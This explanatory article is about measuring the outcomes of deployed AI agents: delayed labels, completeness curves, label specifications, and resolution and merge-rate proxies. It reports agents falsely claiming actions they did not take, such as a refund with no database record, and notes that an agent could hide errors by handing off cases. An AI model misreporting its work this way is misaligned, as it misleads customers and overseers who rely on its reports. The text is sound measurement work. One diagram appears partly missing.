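# Labelling the outcomes of AI agents in production, and correcting for labels that arrive late

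## What an outcome label is and why it arrives late

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task in several steps and acts on other systems, for example by looking up an order, making a payment or changing a file. A run is one complete piece of work by an agent, from the request to the last action. The run's outcome is what it led to in the world, and an outcome label is the recorded judgement of that outcome, usually "correct", "wrong" or "cannot tell". Companies that operate agents calculate error rates from these labels and use the rates to decide whether to widen an agent's powers or take it out of service.

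An agent's outcomes are hard to label because its own account of a run is poor evidence of how the run turned out, and better evidence often arrives only weeks later.

### The log, the final message and the outcome

A fictional online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and the returns policy, and pays or declines. Each run produces a log (also called a transcript or trace) of every tool call and reply, and a final message that the customer reads. The outcome, which is separate from both, is whether the right amount of money reached a person who was entitled to it.

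Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction using a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The two can differ because nothing forces the model's text to match the database.

The log is better evidence because it contains the other systems' replies, but it ends when the run ends. A payment service can accept a request on Tuesday and the bank can reject it on Wednesday. Even an accurate log doesn't show whether the customer sent back the goods or an empty box. Anthropic's guide includes a sample test for a refund agent, and one of its checks is that the refund's status in the database is "processed". On its own, that check would pass even if the customer had no right to the refund.

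An agent's final message can claim an action that never happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted such cases in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs from eight families of models. The runs came from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which a program compares the system's final state with the state the task required. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. The closing message made a false claim of this kind in 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, which is about one in ten of all airline and retail runs. In one example, the agent claimed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the system's state independently, only 3% of the failed runs had such a claim. Advani suspects that the independent check made the difference but does not claim to have isolated the cause.

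These results come from simulations in a single-author workshop paper, and the rates on live customers could be quite different. Advani sorted the closing messages with text patterns, and human readers agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of 200 checked cases. Advani also tested whether other language models could judge the outcome by reading the transcript. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, none of them scored above 0.65 on these runs. Simple word-frequency classifiers reached 0.83, but they were trained on runs whose true outcomes were already known, so a company would need the labels it is trying to obtain before it could train them.

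Agents also sometimes reach the goal and fail to report it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) finds this in many embodied agents, which move about and handle objects. InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state in 399 episodes but never reported finishing in 201 of them; mostly it went on navigating. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same error in only 4 episodes. If we use the agent's own report as the label, differences this large make a comparison of two models partly a comparison of their reporting habits.

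### How companies judge their agents at present

A person or another system has to judge the outcome. That judgement can be wrong or disputed without changing the outcome itself. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and used it to solve a customer's booking problem. This counted as a failure on the test, but Anthropic thinks the customer got a better solution. Reviewers also make plain mistakes, at rates a company can measure and correct for.

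Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, give the broadest picture of current practice. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey, keeping the 86 of 306 responses that described a system in production or in a pilot. Only 31 of these respondents answered the question about evaluation, which allowed several answers. Of those 31, 74% named human verification, 52% a model judge (a language model that assigns labels in place of a human reviewer) and 42% rule-based checks. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also had human experts review the cases in which the judge had low confidence and a random sample of the rest.

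The sample is small and partly self-selected. The researchers began interviewing within their own professional network and expanded from there, the survey respondents probably skew the same way, and most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas. Pan and colleagues do not present their findings as "fixed prevalence estimates". Even a random sample of 31 would give the 74% figure a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 86%. They also write in the abstract that 74% of teams depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but the question allowed several answers, so the responses can show only that those teams use it.

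The 74% also shouldn't be read as a figure about outcome labels because the people in question check an agent's outputs. In production, they often approve a proposed action before anyone carries it out, so they can judge it early, but there is no outcome yet to label. One interviewed team has an agent that helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval, and experts review the outputs that the model judge is unsure about. Yet Pan and colleagues report that this agent gets real-world feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or hold-ups in patients' approvals. Coding agents get faster feedback from compilers and test suites, but a change can pass its tests and still break something a month later.

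Some companies keep checking after launch. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) draws on two and a half years of data from several business agents. During that time, human reviewers independently labelled live traffic, and the developers audited the model judge against those labels. Such an audit tests the judge but doesn't make delayed outcomes happen any sooner.

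### The three parts of the delay

The label delay is the time between the agent's action and the recording of its label. In research on data streams, where a model makes predictions one after another, *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) defines the delay as d = t_Y − t_X, where t_Y is the time the label arrives and t_X is the time the case arrives. The delay can be zero, positive or, if the label never arrives, infinite.

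For an agent, it helps to split the interval at two further dates, when the effect occurs and when someone discovers it. Suppose a customer of the fictional shop asks for an $80 refund and claims to have returned a pair of headphones. The agent accepts the claim and pays.

Suppose an agent issues a refund on 3 March, and $80 leaves the shop's account on 5 March. On 16 March, an auditor finds that there is no returned item. A reviewer then labels the refund "wrong" on 19 March, 16 days after the agent issued it.

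        2 days            11 days            3 days
```

The label delay is 2 + 11 + 3 = 16 days. Each part has its own cause and remedy. More reviewers could save this shop at most three days, while comparing refunds with warehouse records weekly might save most of the eleven.

**The time until the effect occurs** is the bank's processing time in the case of the refund, but in other cases it makes up most of the delay. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the examples of a loan that defaults months after the decision to grant it and a forecast that nobody can check before the date it refers to. A company can't shorten this part of the delay by being more diligent. It can either wait or use an earlier signal and accept the resulting error.

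Part of the delay is the time until somebody notices the problem. In card fraud this is almost all of the delay, since the fraudster gets the money or the goods straight away. Online merchants commonly use the chargeback, the bank's return of the money to the cardholder, as their label for fraud. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that this label comes late because the cardholder needs time to notice the misuse and file a dispute. With refunds, the delay depends largely on whom the mistake hurts. A customer who received too little will probably write within days, but one who received too much has no reason to write, so the error goes unnoticed until an auditor finds it. Anthropic's guide similarly warns that user feedback in general is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems.

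A complaint in an inbox becomes a label only when a reviewer records it, which can take time. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) notes that labels may arrive later in batches, possibly after human review. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a study based on interviews with machine-learning engineers, six participants described delays in getting labels for live predictions. The delays were sometimes unpredictable, and their causes included human review and network problems. One participant said they had "no idea" how well the models performed on live data. Another's organisation hired freelancers who labelled about 20 items a day by hand, a pace at which a thousand cases would take about 50 days. These interviews concerned conventional prediction models rather than agents, but a queue for human review delays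 labels for agents in the same way.

### Cohorts, age and completeness

Measuring an error rate requires many runs, which are usually grouped by time. A cohort is the set of all runs whose actions fall in the same period, here one week. The as-of date is the date on which somebody reads the label records to compute a figure. The cohort's age is the time between its actions and that date.

The headphones case shows why a figure needs its as-of date. The case belongs to the cohort of the week that began on 2 March. An analyst who queries the records on 17 March finds no error, although the auditor discovered it the day before. The same query on 20 March returns a wrong refund, even though the agent has done nothing in between and the money was paid out long before.

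Completeness, written F(a), expresses how far this process has got for a whole cohort:

F(a) = failures recorded by age a ÷ failures that the cohort will eventually turn out to contain

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 cases a week and 40 of them, or 4%, are wrong refunds. Customers and auditors find these errors over five weeks. In the table, each case's age is counted as if the agent had handled all of that week's cases on the same day. All the numbers are invented.

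| Age at the end of | Completeness F(a) | Wrong refunds recorded so far | Recorded during that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| week 1 | 40% | 16 | 16 |
| week 2 | 70% | 28 | 12 |
| week 3 | 85% | 34 | 6 |
| week 4 | 95% | 38 | 4 |
| week 5 | 100% | 40 | 2 |

The headphones case, which had a 16-day delay, is one of the six recorded in the third week. After the fifth week the cohort is mature, meaning nobody expects its labels to change materially.

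*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports a real curve of this kind from a working fraud-detection system, measuring the time from the first fraud on a card to when the card was blocked. 1% of the cards were blocked within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. That is much faster than the invented refund curve, as one would expect when the victim can see the loss on a bank statement.

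The example assumes that all 40 errors come to light. In a real shop, a wrong refund that no customer reports and no auditor samples never enters the records, so its delay, as defined by the subtraction above, is infinite. When a curve measured from those records reaches 100% completeness, the shop has found all the errors it will ever find, but it may have made others.

A wrong refund eventually leads to a complaint or an audit finding, but a correct one produces no event at all. At the end of week 1, 984 of the 1,000 cases have no recorded problem, yet 24 of those are wrong refunds that nobody has recorded yet. Counting all 984 as correct would make the newest week's error rate too low. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this wait for labels the blind period and says that a change in the underlying cases is most likely to go undetected during it.

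Fraud departments have long dealt with the same asymmetry. According to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), fraudulent transactions are labelled quickly, while most genuine ones are labelled only after a fixed waiting period. The shop needs a similar rule, under which a refund with no complaint stays unlabelled until enough time has passed for the lack of a complaint to count as evidence.

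## Writing the label specification

The shop's rule about waiting for complaints belongs in a label specification, the document that reviewers and programs follow when they label outcomes. A complete specification has eleven fields: the unit, the eligible runs, the outcome statement, the admissible evidence, the label values, the severity grades, the cause, the observation window, the order of precedence among sources, the conditions for reopening a label, and the version number. It helps to settle them in roughly this order because some fields depend on earlier ones. A sensible observation window, for instance, depends on which evidence to wait for.

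### Unit, eligible runs and outcome statement

The unit is whatever receives one label. Suppose a shop owes a customer $80. Its agent pays $60 in one run, the customer writes again, and the agent pays the missing $20 in another. If the shop labels each run, it records one error in two runs. If it labels each case, meaning all the runs about one request, it records no error, since the customer ended up with the right amount. If it labels each step, and the two runs contained 20 tool calls, it records one error in 20.

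Step labels show where the agent went wrong and suit actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as payments. But they take a lot of work, and hundreds of harmless look-ups make the error rate look tiny. Runs are the easiest unit to count because each has its own log. Cases come closest to what the customer experienced, but the shop needs a rule for linking runs. Labelling whole customers can reveal patterns that no single case contains, such as six "lost" parcels in two months, but the wait is much longer.

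Eligibility should depend only on facts known when the request arrives. Suppose staff take over 100 of the week's 1,000 cases, and in 20 of these the agent had already made a wrong refund. Dropping the 100 cases would lower the error rate from 40 in 1,000 (4%) to 20 in 900 (2.2%), and an agent could lower its measured error rate by handing over cases it had just got wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) guards against this by fixing the denominators in advance, however the conversation ends. Eligibility rules can also exclude a lot of material for good reasons. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026), a study of deployed agent software, began with 574 code repositories and excluded 82 that were out of scope and 59 that were collections, leaving 433 systems to analyse.

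The outcome statement is a sentence about the world that evidence can show to be true or false, such as "The customer received the amount that the returns policy grants" rather than "The agent was helpful". Each property needs its own statement, because one run can satisfy some and violate others. Im and a colleague labelled 120 simulated airline and retail conversations on three questions: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it kept to the policy, and whether its decision to change data (or leave it alone) was right. Of these conversations, 68 passed on the first question, 83 on the second and 67 on the third, but only 55 passed on all three. For example, an agent that confirms the right request and then applies it to the wrong item keeps to the policy but fails on the other two questions.

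A company can also write down, for each type of request, whether the agent should change anything. Im compared this expectation with what the agent did, which gives four combinations: a correct action, a missed action, a correct refusal, and a forbidden change. This check caught all 11 forbidden changes in the labelled sample, but only 24 of the 53 conversations in which human labellers marked the decision as wrong. In most of the 29 it missed, a change was due but the agent got its content or timing wrong. A refund statement therefore has to name the amount and the recipient as well.

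### Judging the action apart from its result

The outcome of a decision doesn't always reflect how well it was made. The table divides the shop's 1,000 cases by the quality of the decision and by the outcome. The counts are invented, and we assume the evidence is sufficient to classify every case.

| | Right result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound action** | The warehouse has checked in the headphones, and the agent pays $80. (930 cases) | The warehouse has scanned a sealed parcel, the policy allows payment on the scan, and the box turns out to be empty. (10 cases) |
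| **Unsound action** | The agent pays without checking, but the headphones had in fact arrived. (30 cases) | The agent pays without checking, and nothing ever arrives. (30 cases) |

The error rate is 4% when judged by results and 6% when judged by actions. A shop that looks only at results would miss 30 careless payments and blame the agent for 10 bad results it could not have avoided. Careless payments that happen to turn out well matter because the same carelessness may cause a bad result next time. They also seem to be common in at least one setting. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues of the airline tasks in tau2-bench, the public benchmark Advani used, in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final state was right.

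Reviewers find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result once they know the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same odds in both versions. Over seven such pairs, the gap averaged 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey also asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but their ratings still showed the bias.

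That experiment was very small, but a preregistered replication found the same effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed the heart case to 692 online participants, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Among the 44 participants who thought the outcome should not count, the averages still differed, at 1.71 and 0.96. The participants were lay people rating a single medical story, so these numbers should not be applied to refunds. But they give good reason to doubt that telling reviewers in the guidelines to ignore the outcome will be enough.

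The remedy is to have the reviewer judge the action before she knows the result, so that the result can't sway her. She sees the request, the policy and everything the agent's tools had returned before the payment, and records "sound", "unsound" or "cannot tell". After she saves this judgement, the labelling software shows her the warehouse record, the bank's reply and any complaint, and she uses these to label the result. Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither experiment included people who saw no outcome, so the experiments don't measure how much this would help.

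The labeller may still guess a hidden result. If every case in her queue comes from the complaints department, she knows that something went wrong before she opens the file, so the queue needs randomly chosen cases as well. Where the result can't be hidden, asking her to write down the agent's reasons before she labels the case may help somewhat. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions reduced the bias.

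Baron and Hershey accept the result as legitimate evidence when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, because a bad result then makes it more likely that there were warning signs. This matters less for an agent if the log contains everything the agent saw, which needs checking. While preparing the files for the reviewers, Im discovered that the software had cut off long tool results, and had to regenerate all of them.

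Earlier verdicts can bias model judges too. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to tools confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, but still failed the run with a score of 0.70 because a false note from an earlier "expert" check had called the run faulty. Without the note, the score was 0.99. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested an explicit warning against such influence on one combination of model and task, and the warning did not reduce it. Withholding the earlier verdict is safer than asking the judge to disregard it.

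### Evidence and label values

The evidence field lists the records that may support a label and what each can establish. A bank confirmation can show that $80 arrived, but not that the customer had a right to it. The agent's closing message can show neither. Im's guidelines restrict reviewers to the policy and the evidence in front of them, so reviewers can't rely on hunches about how agents usually behave. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* goes further and ties its labels to a file and line of code. The shop can similarly require a record number for every label.

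Besides "correct" and "wrong", the shop needs two label values for cases in which nobody has established an error. "Not yet known" means that evidence may still arrive. "Cannot tell" means that the evidence is insufficient after somebody has looked or the waiting time has run out. Suppose the week's 1,000 cases develop as follows, with the same 16 and 40 recorded errors as before.

| At the end of | Correct | Wrong | Cannot tell | Not yet known |
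|---|---|---|---|---|
| week 1 | 300 | 16 | 20 | 664 |
| week 5 | 935 | 40 | 25 | 0 |

If the shop counts silence as success, this cohort's error rate rises from 1.6% at the end of week 1 to 4.0% at the end of week 5.

Leaving out the unsettled cases doesn't solve this. The error rate at the end of week 1 would then be 16 in 316, or 5.1%. That is too high, because by then customers and auditors have found 40% of the errors, while the records have confirmed only 32% of the correct cases. After one week, the shop knows for certain only that the rate lies between 1.6% and 70%, which it would reach if every unsettled case were wrong. To narrow that range, the shop needs to know how quickly labels usually arrive.

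At the end of week 5, the remaining uncertainty comes from the 25 "cannot tell" cases, and waiting longer will not remove it. The error rate is 4.0% if they were all correct and 6.5% if they were all wrong. The US government has dealt with such cases in two ways. Under the 2018 rules described in its *payment accuracy FAQ*, a payment counted as improper if the documents needed to check it were missing, so the shop would report 6.5%. *Requirements for Payment Integrity Improvement* (2021), from the government's budget office, OMB, made "unknown payments" a separate category, so the shop would report 4.0% wrong and 2.5% unknown. Counting missing documents as errors gives staff a reason to keep records, but it also combines filing errors and payment errors in one rate.

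A lack of complaints can still count as evidence when somebody would have complained about a problem. After five weeks of silence, the shop can reasonably assume that the customer received the $80, but not that the returned box was full. The specification should therefore accept silence in place of a bank confirmation, but never in place of a warehouse record.

### Actions that somebody stopped

Many companies have a person or a safeguard approve an agent's actions before they take effect. If the approver stops a wrong refund, no money leaves the account, nobody complains, and an auditor finds nothing, so the results don't show the error the company wants to count.

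Suppose the agent handles 1,000 cases in a week and proposes 50 wrong refunds, of which an approver stops 10. The approver also stops 5 refunds that were due, which staff pay by hand a day later. Judged by final results, 40 cases went wrong, so the error rate is 4%. The agent's own error rate is 5%, which is the rate a shop should expect if it removes the approver. Counting all 15 stops as agent errors would be wrong, because 5 were the approver's mistakes.

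Automated safeguards make such mistakes too. Im tested a model that checked each change before the agent could make it. In one retail conversation, it rejected a legitimate order change five times. From the second rejection on, the reason it gave was that nobody had confirmed the order's status. The status was in the record at character 950, but the model received only the first 800 characters. The safeguard eventually ended the conversation with the order unchanged.

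Each stopped action therefore gets its own label, either "stopped, would have been wrong", "stopped, was due" or "stopped, cannot tell", and a note of who or what stopped it. Since there is no result to look at, the reviewer decides by asking whether the customer had a right to the money. She also needs to see the rejected drafts, which in Im's set-up appeared only in a separate trace, not in the conversation. In another conversation, the agent gave up after three rejections, and the run ended as "completed" with no record of a block.

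### Severity, cause and rules for changing a label

A $5 overpayment and a $5,000 payment to a stranger each count as one wrong refund, so the specification needs severity grades. These should be based on something a reviewer can look up, such as the amount. The shop can grade either the loss that occurred or the loss that could have occurred. Actual loss is easier to establish and suits a quality figure. Potential loss suits a safety figure because it grades a stopped $5,000 payment by the full amount. Either way, the reviewer should grade severity last, because the size of the loss may influence their other judgments. Baron and Hershey mention an earlier study by Walster in which people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was greater.

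The cause belongs in a separate field, as it does in OMB's scheme, because people can agree that a refund was wrong long before they agree on why. A separate field also lets the shop record that a customer deceived the agent without relabelling the refund as correct. A short list of causes, including "other" and "not known", is easier to fill in consistently than free text.

The observation window starts with the agent's action and must have the same length for every case. Otherwise, older cases look worse simply because complaints about them have had more time to arrive. With the delays in the refund example, a 14-day window would catch 28 of the 40 errors and a 35-day window would catch all of them. The shorter window gives the shop an error rate three weeks earlier, but the rate is 2.8% instead of 4.0%. It may still work for comparing weeks, provided the share of errors that surface within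 14 days stays the same.

Sources will sometimes conflict. For example, the warehouse may have no record of a parcel for which the customer has a carrier's receipt. For routine conflicts, a fixed ranking of sources by how directly they bear on the outcome statement works better than using the latest entry, which is simple but could let a mistaken complaint override an earlier, careful audit. A second reviewer can decide the remaining conflicts. The shop should keep the original labels after the reviewer decides, as Im did for the 62 conversations on which the two annotators disagreed.

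New evidence can also arrive after somebody has assigned a label. Suppose the reviewer labels the refund "wrong", and two weeks later, on 2 April, a warehouse worker finds the missing headphones on the wrong shelf. Never reopening labels would keep the shop's figures stable but leave in an error that it knows didn't happen, while letting anyone reopen a label at any time would mean the figures never settle. A reasonable compromise is to reopen a label only on new admissible evidence and before a set date, and to keep the old label alongside the new one, with the date of each. Here the result becomes "correct", but the action remains unsound because the agent paid without checking.

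### Two specifications for the refund agent

A quality figure and a safety figure need separate specifications, since they differ in almost every field. The thresholds and deadlines below are invented.

| Field | Quality: "case settled correctly" | Safety: "money moved without authority" |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The case: all runs about one refund request | The step: each payment instruction, including rejected drafts |
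| Eligible runs | All requests about real orders, including those that staff take over. A case stays eligible if the customer leaves after confirming the refund. | All instructions concerning real accounts, whether or not the payment succeeded |
| Outcome statement | By day 35 the customer has received the amount that the returns policy grants, which may be zero. | The agent caused a payment that its permissions and the policy did not allow at that moment. A later reversal does not change the label. |
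| Admissible evidence | Order record, policy, warehouse record and bank confirmation. After 35 days, silence can replace the bank confirmation only. | Log up to the instruction, permissions and policy in force at the time, and the payment service's record. Later warehouse finds do not count. |
| Label values | Correct, wrong, cannot tell, not yet known. Reviewers label the action beforehand as sound, unsound or cannot tell, and label each stopped payment separately. | Authorised and paid; unauthorised and paid; unauthorised but stopped; authorised but stopped; cannot tell; not yet known |
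| Severity | Actual loss to the shop or customer: under $20, $20 to $500, over $500 | Amount of the instruction, paid or not: under $100, $100 to $1,000, over $1,000. Any payment to a stranger gets the top grade. |
| Cause | Missing check, misread policy, faulty record, deception by the customer, other, not known | Missing check, exceeded limit, wrong recipient, manipulation by an outsider, other, not known |
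| Observation window | 35 days from the agent's first payment or refusal | 180 days from the instruction, to include two quarterly audits |
| Precedence | Warehouse and bank records, then the order record, then the customer's statement. A second reviewer settles the rest. | Permission and payment records, then the reviewer's reading. If reviewers differ, the more serious label stands until a third decides. |
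| Reopening | On new admissible evidence, until day 90 | On new admissible evidence, at any time |
| Version | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The case of the misplaced headphones gets a different label in each column. It is now "correct" in the quality figure, because the customer was entitled to the $80 they received. It remains "unauthorised and paid" in the safety figure, assuming the policy required a warehouse scan before payment.

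### Two cases that changed the rules

Written rules still leave room for disagreement. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde had ten written criteria for choosing studies for a literature review, but when two of the three researchers applied them to full texts, they agreed only modestly more often than they would have by chance (*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, 2026). A pilot, in which two people label the same cases independently, shows where the wording fails. Suppose the shop's reviewers try version 1.0 on 200 cases and get stuck on two kinds of case.

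In one case the agent pays $180 instead of $80, notices the mistake two minutes later and recovers $100. One reviewer labels the case "wrong" and the other "correct". Im's annotators had the same problem when judging whether agents had followed the policy. They decided to count an agent as compliant if it corrected its own mistake during the conversation, and then judged all 120 conversations again for compliance. The shop can follow this rule for the quality figure, since the customer has the right amount by day 35. But it should still count the mistake in the safety figure, because the agent sent $100 without authority and the next recipient may not return it. Version 1.1 therefore includes the sentence about later reversals.

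In the other kind of case, a customer confirms a refund and closes the chat, and the agent never pays it. Version 1.0 excluded abandoned conversations. Im had seven such cases and ruled that a confirmed request remains the agent's job even if the customer leaves. Im made this ruling only in the final meeting about disagreements, after the independent labelling was over. The annotators had practised on a single conversation before they began. For *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, by contrast, two authors first labelled a pilot sample of 148 repositories.

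This revision can change the error rate considerably. Suppose six of the 200 pilot cases ended this way, and the customer was owed money in each. Under version 1.0, the shop counts 8 errors in 194 eligible cases, or 4.1%. Under version 1.1, it counts 14 in 200, or 7.0%, even though the agent's work is the same. Each label therefore has to include its version number, and the shop should keep the pilot cases labelled under both versions so it can tell a change in the rules from a change in the agent.

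## When a system event stands in for the outcome

A reviewer takes several minutes to label a case under a full specification. At ten minutes each, the shop's 1,000 weekly cases would take about 167 hours, so the shop will be tempted to use an event that its software already records. A system label is one that a program derives from such an event, for instance a reopened ticket or a reverted code change. It takes almost no effort to produce, is available as soon as the event occurs, and covers every run.

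The program labels every case only because it marks those with no event as "correct". Cases that are "not yet known" or "cannot tell" are therefore counted as successes. The harm depends on how many failures produce no event. In customer support, companies already pay invoices based on such labels, and in software development, researchers use them to compare agents.

### How Zendesk and Fin count a resolved conversation

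Zendesk sells customer-service software, including AI agents, and charges for each "automated resolution". According to its help page on pricing, a conversation with a bot counts as one after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation has found the bot's response relevant and the conversation ended in one of several ways. The customer may have clicked "Yes, problem solved", opened a help article that the bot suggested, or reached the last step of a scripted answer. If the customer gave no feedback, whether the conversation counts depends on the AI evaluation. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* gives the same 72-hour rule for web chat and for services such as WhatsApp. A relevant response can still be wrong. In the shop's example, only 40% of wrong refunds come to light within a week, so even fewer would be found within 72 hours.

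In May 2026, Zendesk (2026) split the conversations that its agents handle alone into two groups. In a "contained resolution", the agent handles a meaningful request without human involvement or follow-up. A "verified resolution" also needs signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Zendesk used to calculate its automated resolution rate as verified resolutions divided by all conversations, and it now adds contained resolutions to the numerator. Suppose that of 1,000 conversations, 100 are small talk, 300 end with a human, 200 are contained resolutions and 400 are verified resolutions. The rate is 40% under the old formula and 60% under the new one.

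Zendesk warned its customers that their rates might rise. It also relabelled up to two years of old conversations, which keeps the trend on the dashboard consistent. But a company that saved its April figures in April can no longer compare them with the dashboard's current figures for that month.

Intercom's AI agent, Fin, has a looser rule. In Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes*, a resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks" after the last answer. It is "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for a person or saying that the answer didn't help. Both count equally towards the resolution rate, and the definition of an assumed resolution doesn't require checking the answer.

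Intercom also recently changed the denominator to exclude conversations in which Fin was active but had no opportunity to resolve anything, for instance because the company had told it to pass that topic to staff. If Fin resolves 600 of 1,000 conversations and Intercom excludes 200 of the others, the rate rises from 60% to 75%.

### One customer who gives up

Suppose the fictional shop owes a customer $80, but the payment failed and nobody noticed. She asks the agent where her money is, and it replies that refunds take five to seven business days. She decides writing again is pointless, closes the chat and never gets the money. Under the shop's specification, the case is "wrong" because she has not received the right amount by day 35.

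Fin counts the conversation as an assumed resolution because she doesn't reply. Zendesk counts it as a verified resolution if its AI evaluation accepts the agent's reply. Otherwise, it is probably a contained resolution, which the shop doesn't pay for but which still raises the displayed rate. In its marketing article *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters*, Zendesk uses almost the same exchange as an example of what its competitors wrongly count as resolved. It complains that many platforms log a resolution after a short fixed time, whether or not the customer got what they needed. Zendesk's evaluation could catch the bad reply, but only if the evaluating model checks for the missing payment as well as for a sensible answer.

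The label changes if she does something else.

| What the customer does | Zendesk | Fin |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves and never returns | Verified or contained, depending on the AI evaluation | Assumed resolution |
| Writes "That didn't help" and leaves | Not verified. The definition of "contained" does not mention feedback. | Not resolved, but "deflected" |
| Asks for a person, who then helps | Assisted escalation | Escalated |
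| Returns to the same chat on day 5 | Counted on day 3 | Intercom withdraws the resolution, according to users |
| Emails or phones on day 5 | Counted on day 3 | The resolution stands, according to users |

"Deflected" is a separate, broader measure. Fin's deflection rate includes customers who left before they got an answer and those who left after reacting negatively to one. A company that counts deflections as successes therefore includes some customers who said the agent had failed them.

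The entries about returning customers come from *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), a thread on Intercom's user forum. The person who started it disclosed an interest in building an auditing product, and the replies are anecdotes. One participant, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, had audited Fin's resolutions and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. In most of these, Fin had given a good answer that the customer hadn't followed or hadn't liked. This is reassuring for an agent that answers questions, but another participant pointed out that "resolved" is a much less informative label once the agent issues refunds, because a customer can leave happy after reading that the money is on its way, even if the payment didn't go through. Advani's simulated agents often made such false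 claims when they failed.

Intercom now reports some of the returns. *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (Osmundsen, 2026) asked the company in May to count customers who open a new conversation soon after a resolution, and Intercom marked the request as released in June. The metric's 24-hour version divides the returning conversations by all conversations created in the period, not by resolutions. If Fin resolves 500 of 1,000 conversations and 50 of the 1,000 come from customers returning within a day, the recontact rate is 5%, although a return followed one resolution in ten. The metric also can't include calls to a telephone system outside Intercom, and its definition does not distinguish customers who return with the same problem from those who have a new question.

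Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions, and TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes* reports that the company verifies them with its own evaluation model. The buyer's bill therefore depends on the seller's model. There's no evidence here that Zendesk or Intercom inflates its counts, but a buyer has good reason to check them. Since May, Zendesk (2026) has listed the tickets it counts as automated resolutions, so a buyer knows which ones to examine.

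### Merged and rejected pull requests

A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers either merge into the code or close. The hosting site records the decision, so the merge rate is a convenient measure of success. But it is an imperfect one, because a maintainer can close a good change, or repair a bad one before merging it.

For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) collected 11,048 closed pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source projects and kept the 9,799 on which a human had commented. They drew 353 rejected and 364 merged pull requests from these. Two people independently read the comments, test results and later commits (recorded changes to the code) of each to find the reasons for the decision.

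Only 126 of the 353 rejected pull requests (35.7%) showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) were rejected for workflow reasons, for example because the change duplicated another or somebody had submitted it only as a test. The remaining 117 (33.1%) showed no visible reason, often because a maintainer had closed them without comment. Among the 364 merged pull requests, 56 (15.4%) had needed a reviewer's involvement. The agent revised its work after feedback in half of these, and a reviewer added commits in the other half. A further 20 (5.5%) left too little evidence to tell.

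The maintainers merged 63% of the 9,799 pull requests, but that figure understates how often the agents' work was acceptable. Reading it as a success rate implies that the agents failed 37% of the time. If we apply the sample's percentages to all 9,799, they visibly failed in about 13%, and in at most 25% if every unexplained rejection was also their fault. The merge rate also overstates how often the agents succeeded unaided, because only 50% to 53% of the pull requests were merged without visible help from a reviewer.

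Using merges as the outcome distorts comparisons between agents even more. Maintainers merged 71% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 54% of those from Devin, an agent made to carry out whole tasks on its own. But a clear agent failure explained 48% of Codex's sampled rejections and only 24% of Devin's. Multiplying these shares by the rejection rates gives clear failures in about 14% of Codex's pull requests and 11% of Devin's, so Codex does worse on this measure despite its higher merge rate. If every unexplained rejection was also an agent failure, the rates would be 24% and 25%, so the data can't show which agent failed more often. Peralta and colleagues suspect that part of the difference comes from the projects, since some have stricter tests and review customs.

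### What happens to the code after the merge

A merge records maintainers' judgment of a change on the day they accepted it. Later edits might show whether that judgment was right, and version-control software records every edit. Researchers have therefore started to follow agents' code line by line and measure how long it "survives", or stays unmodified.

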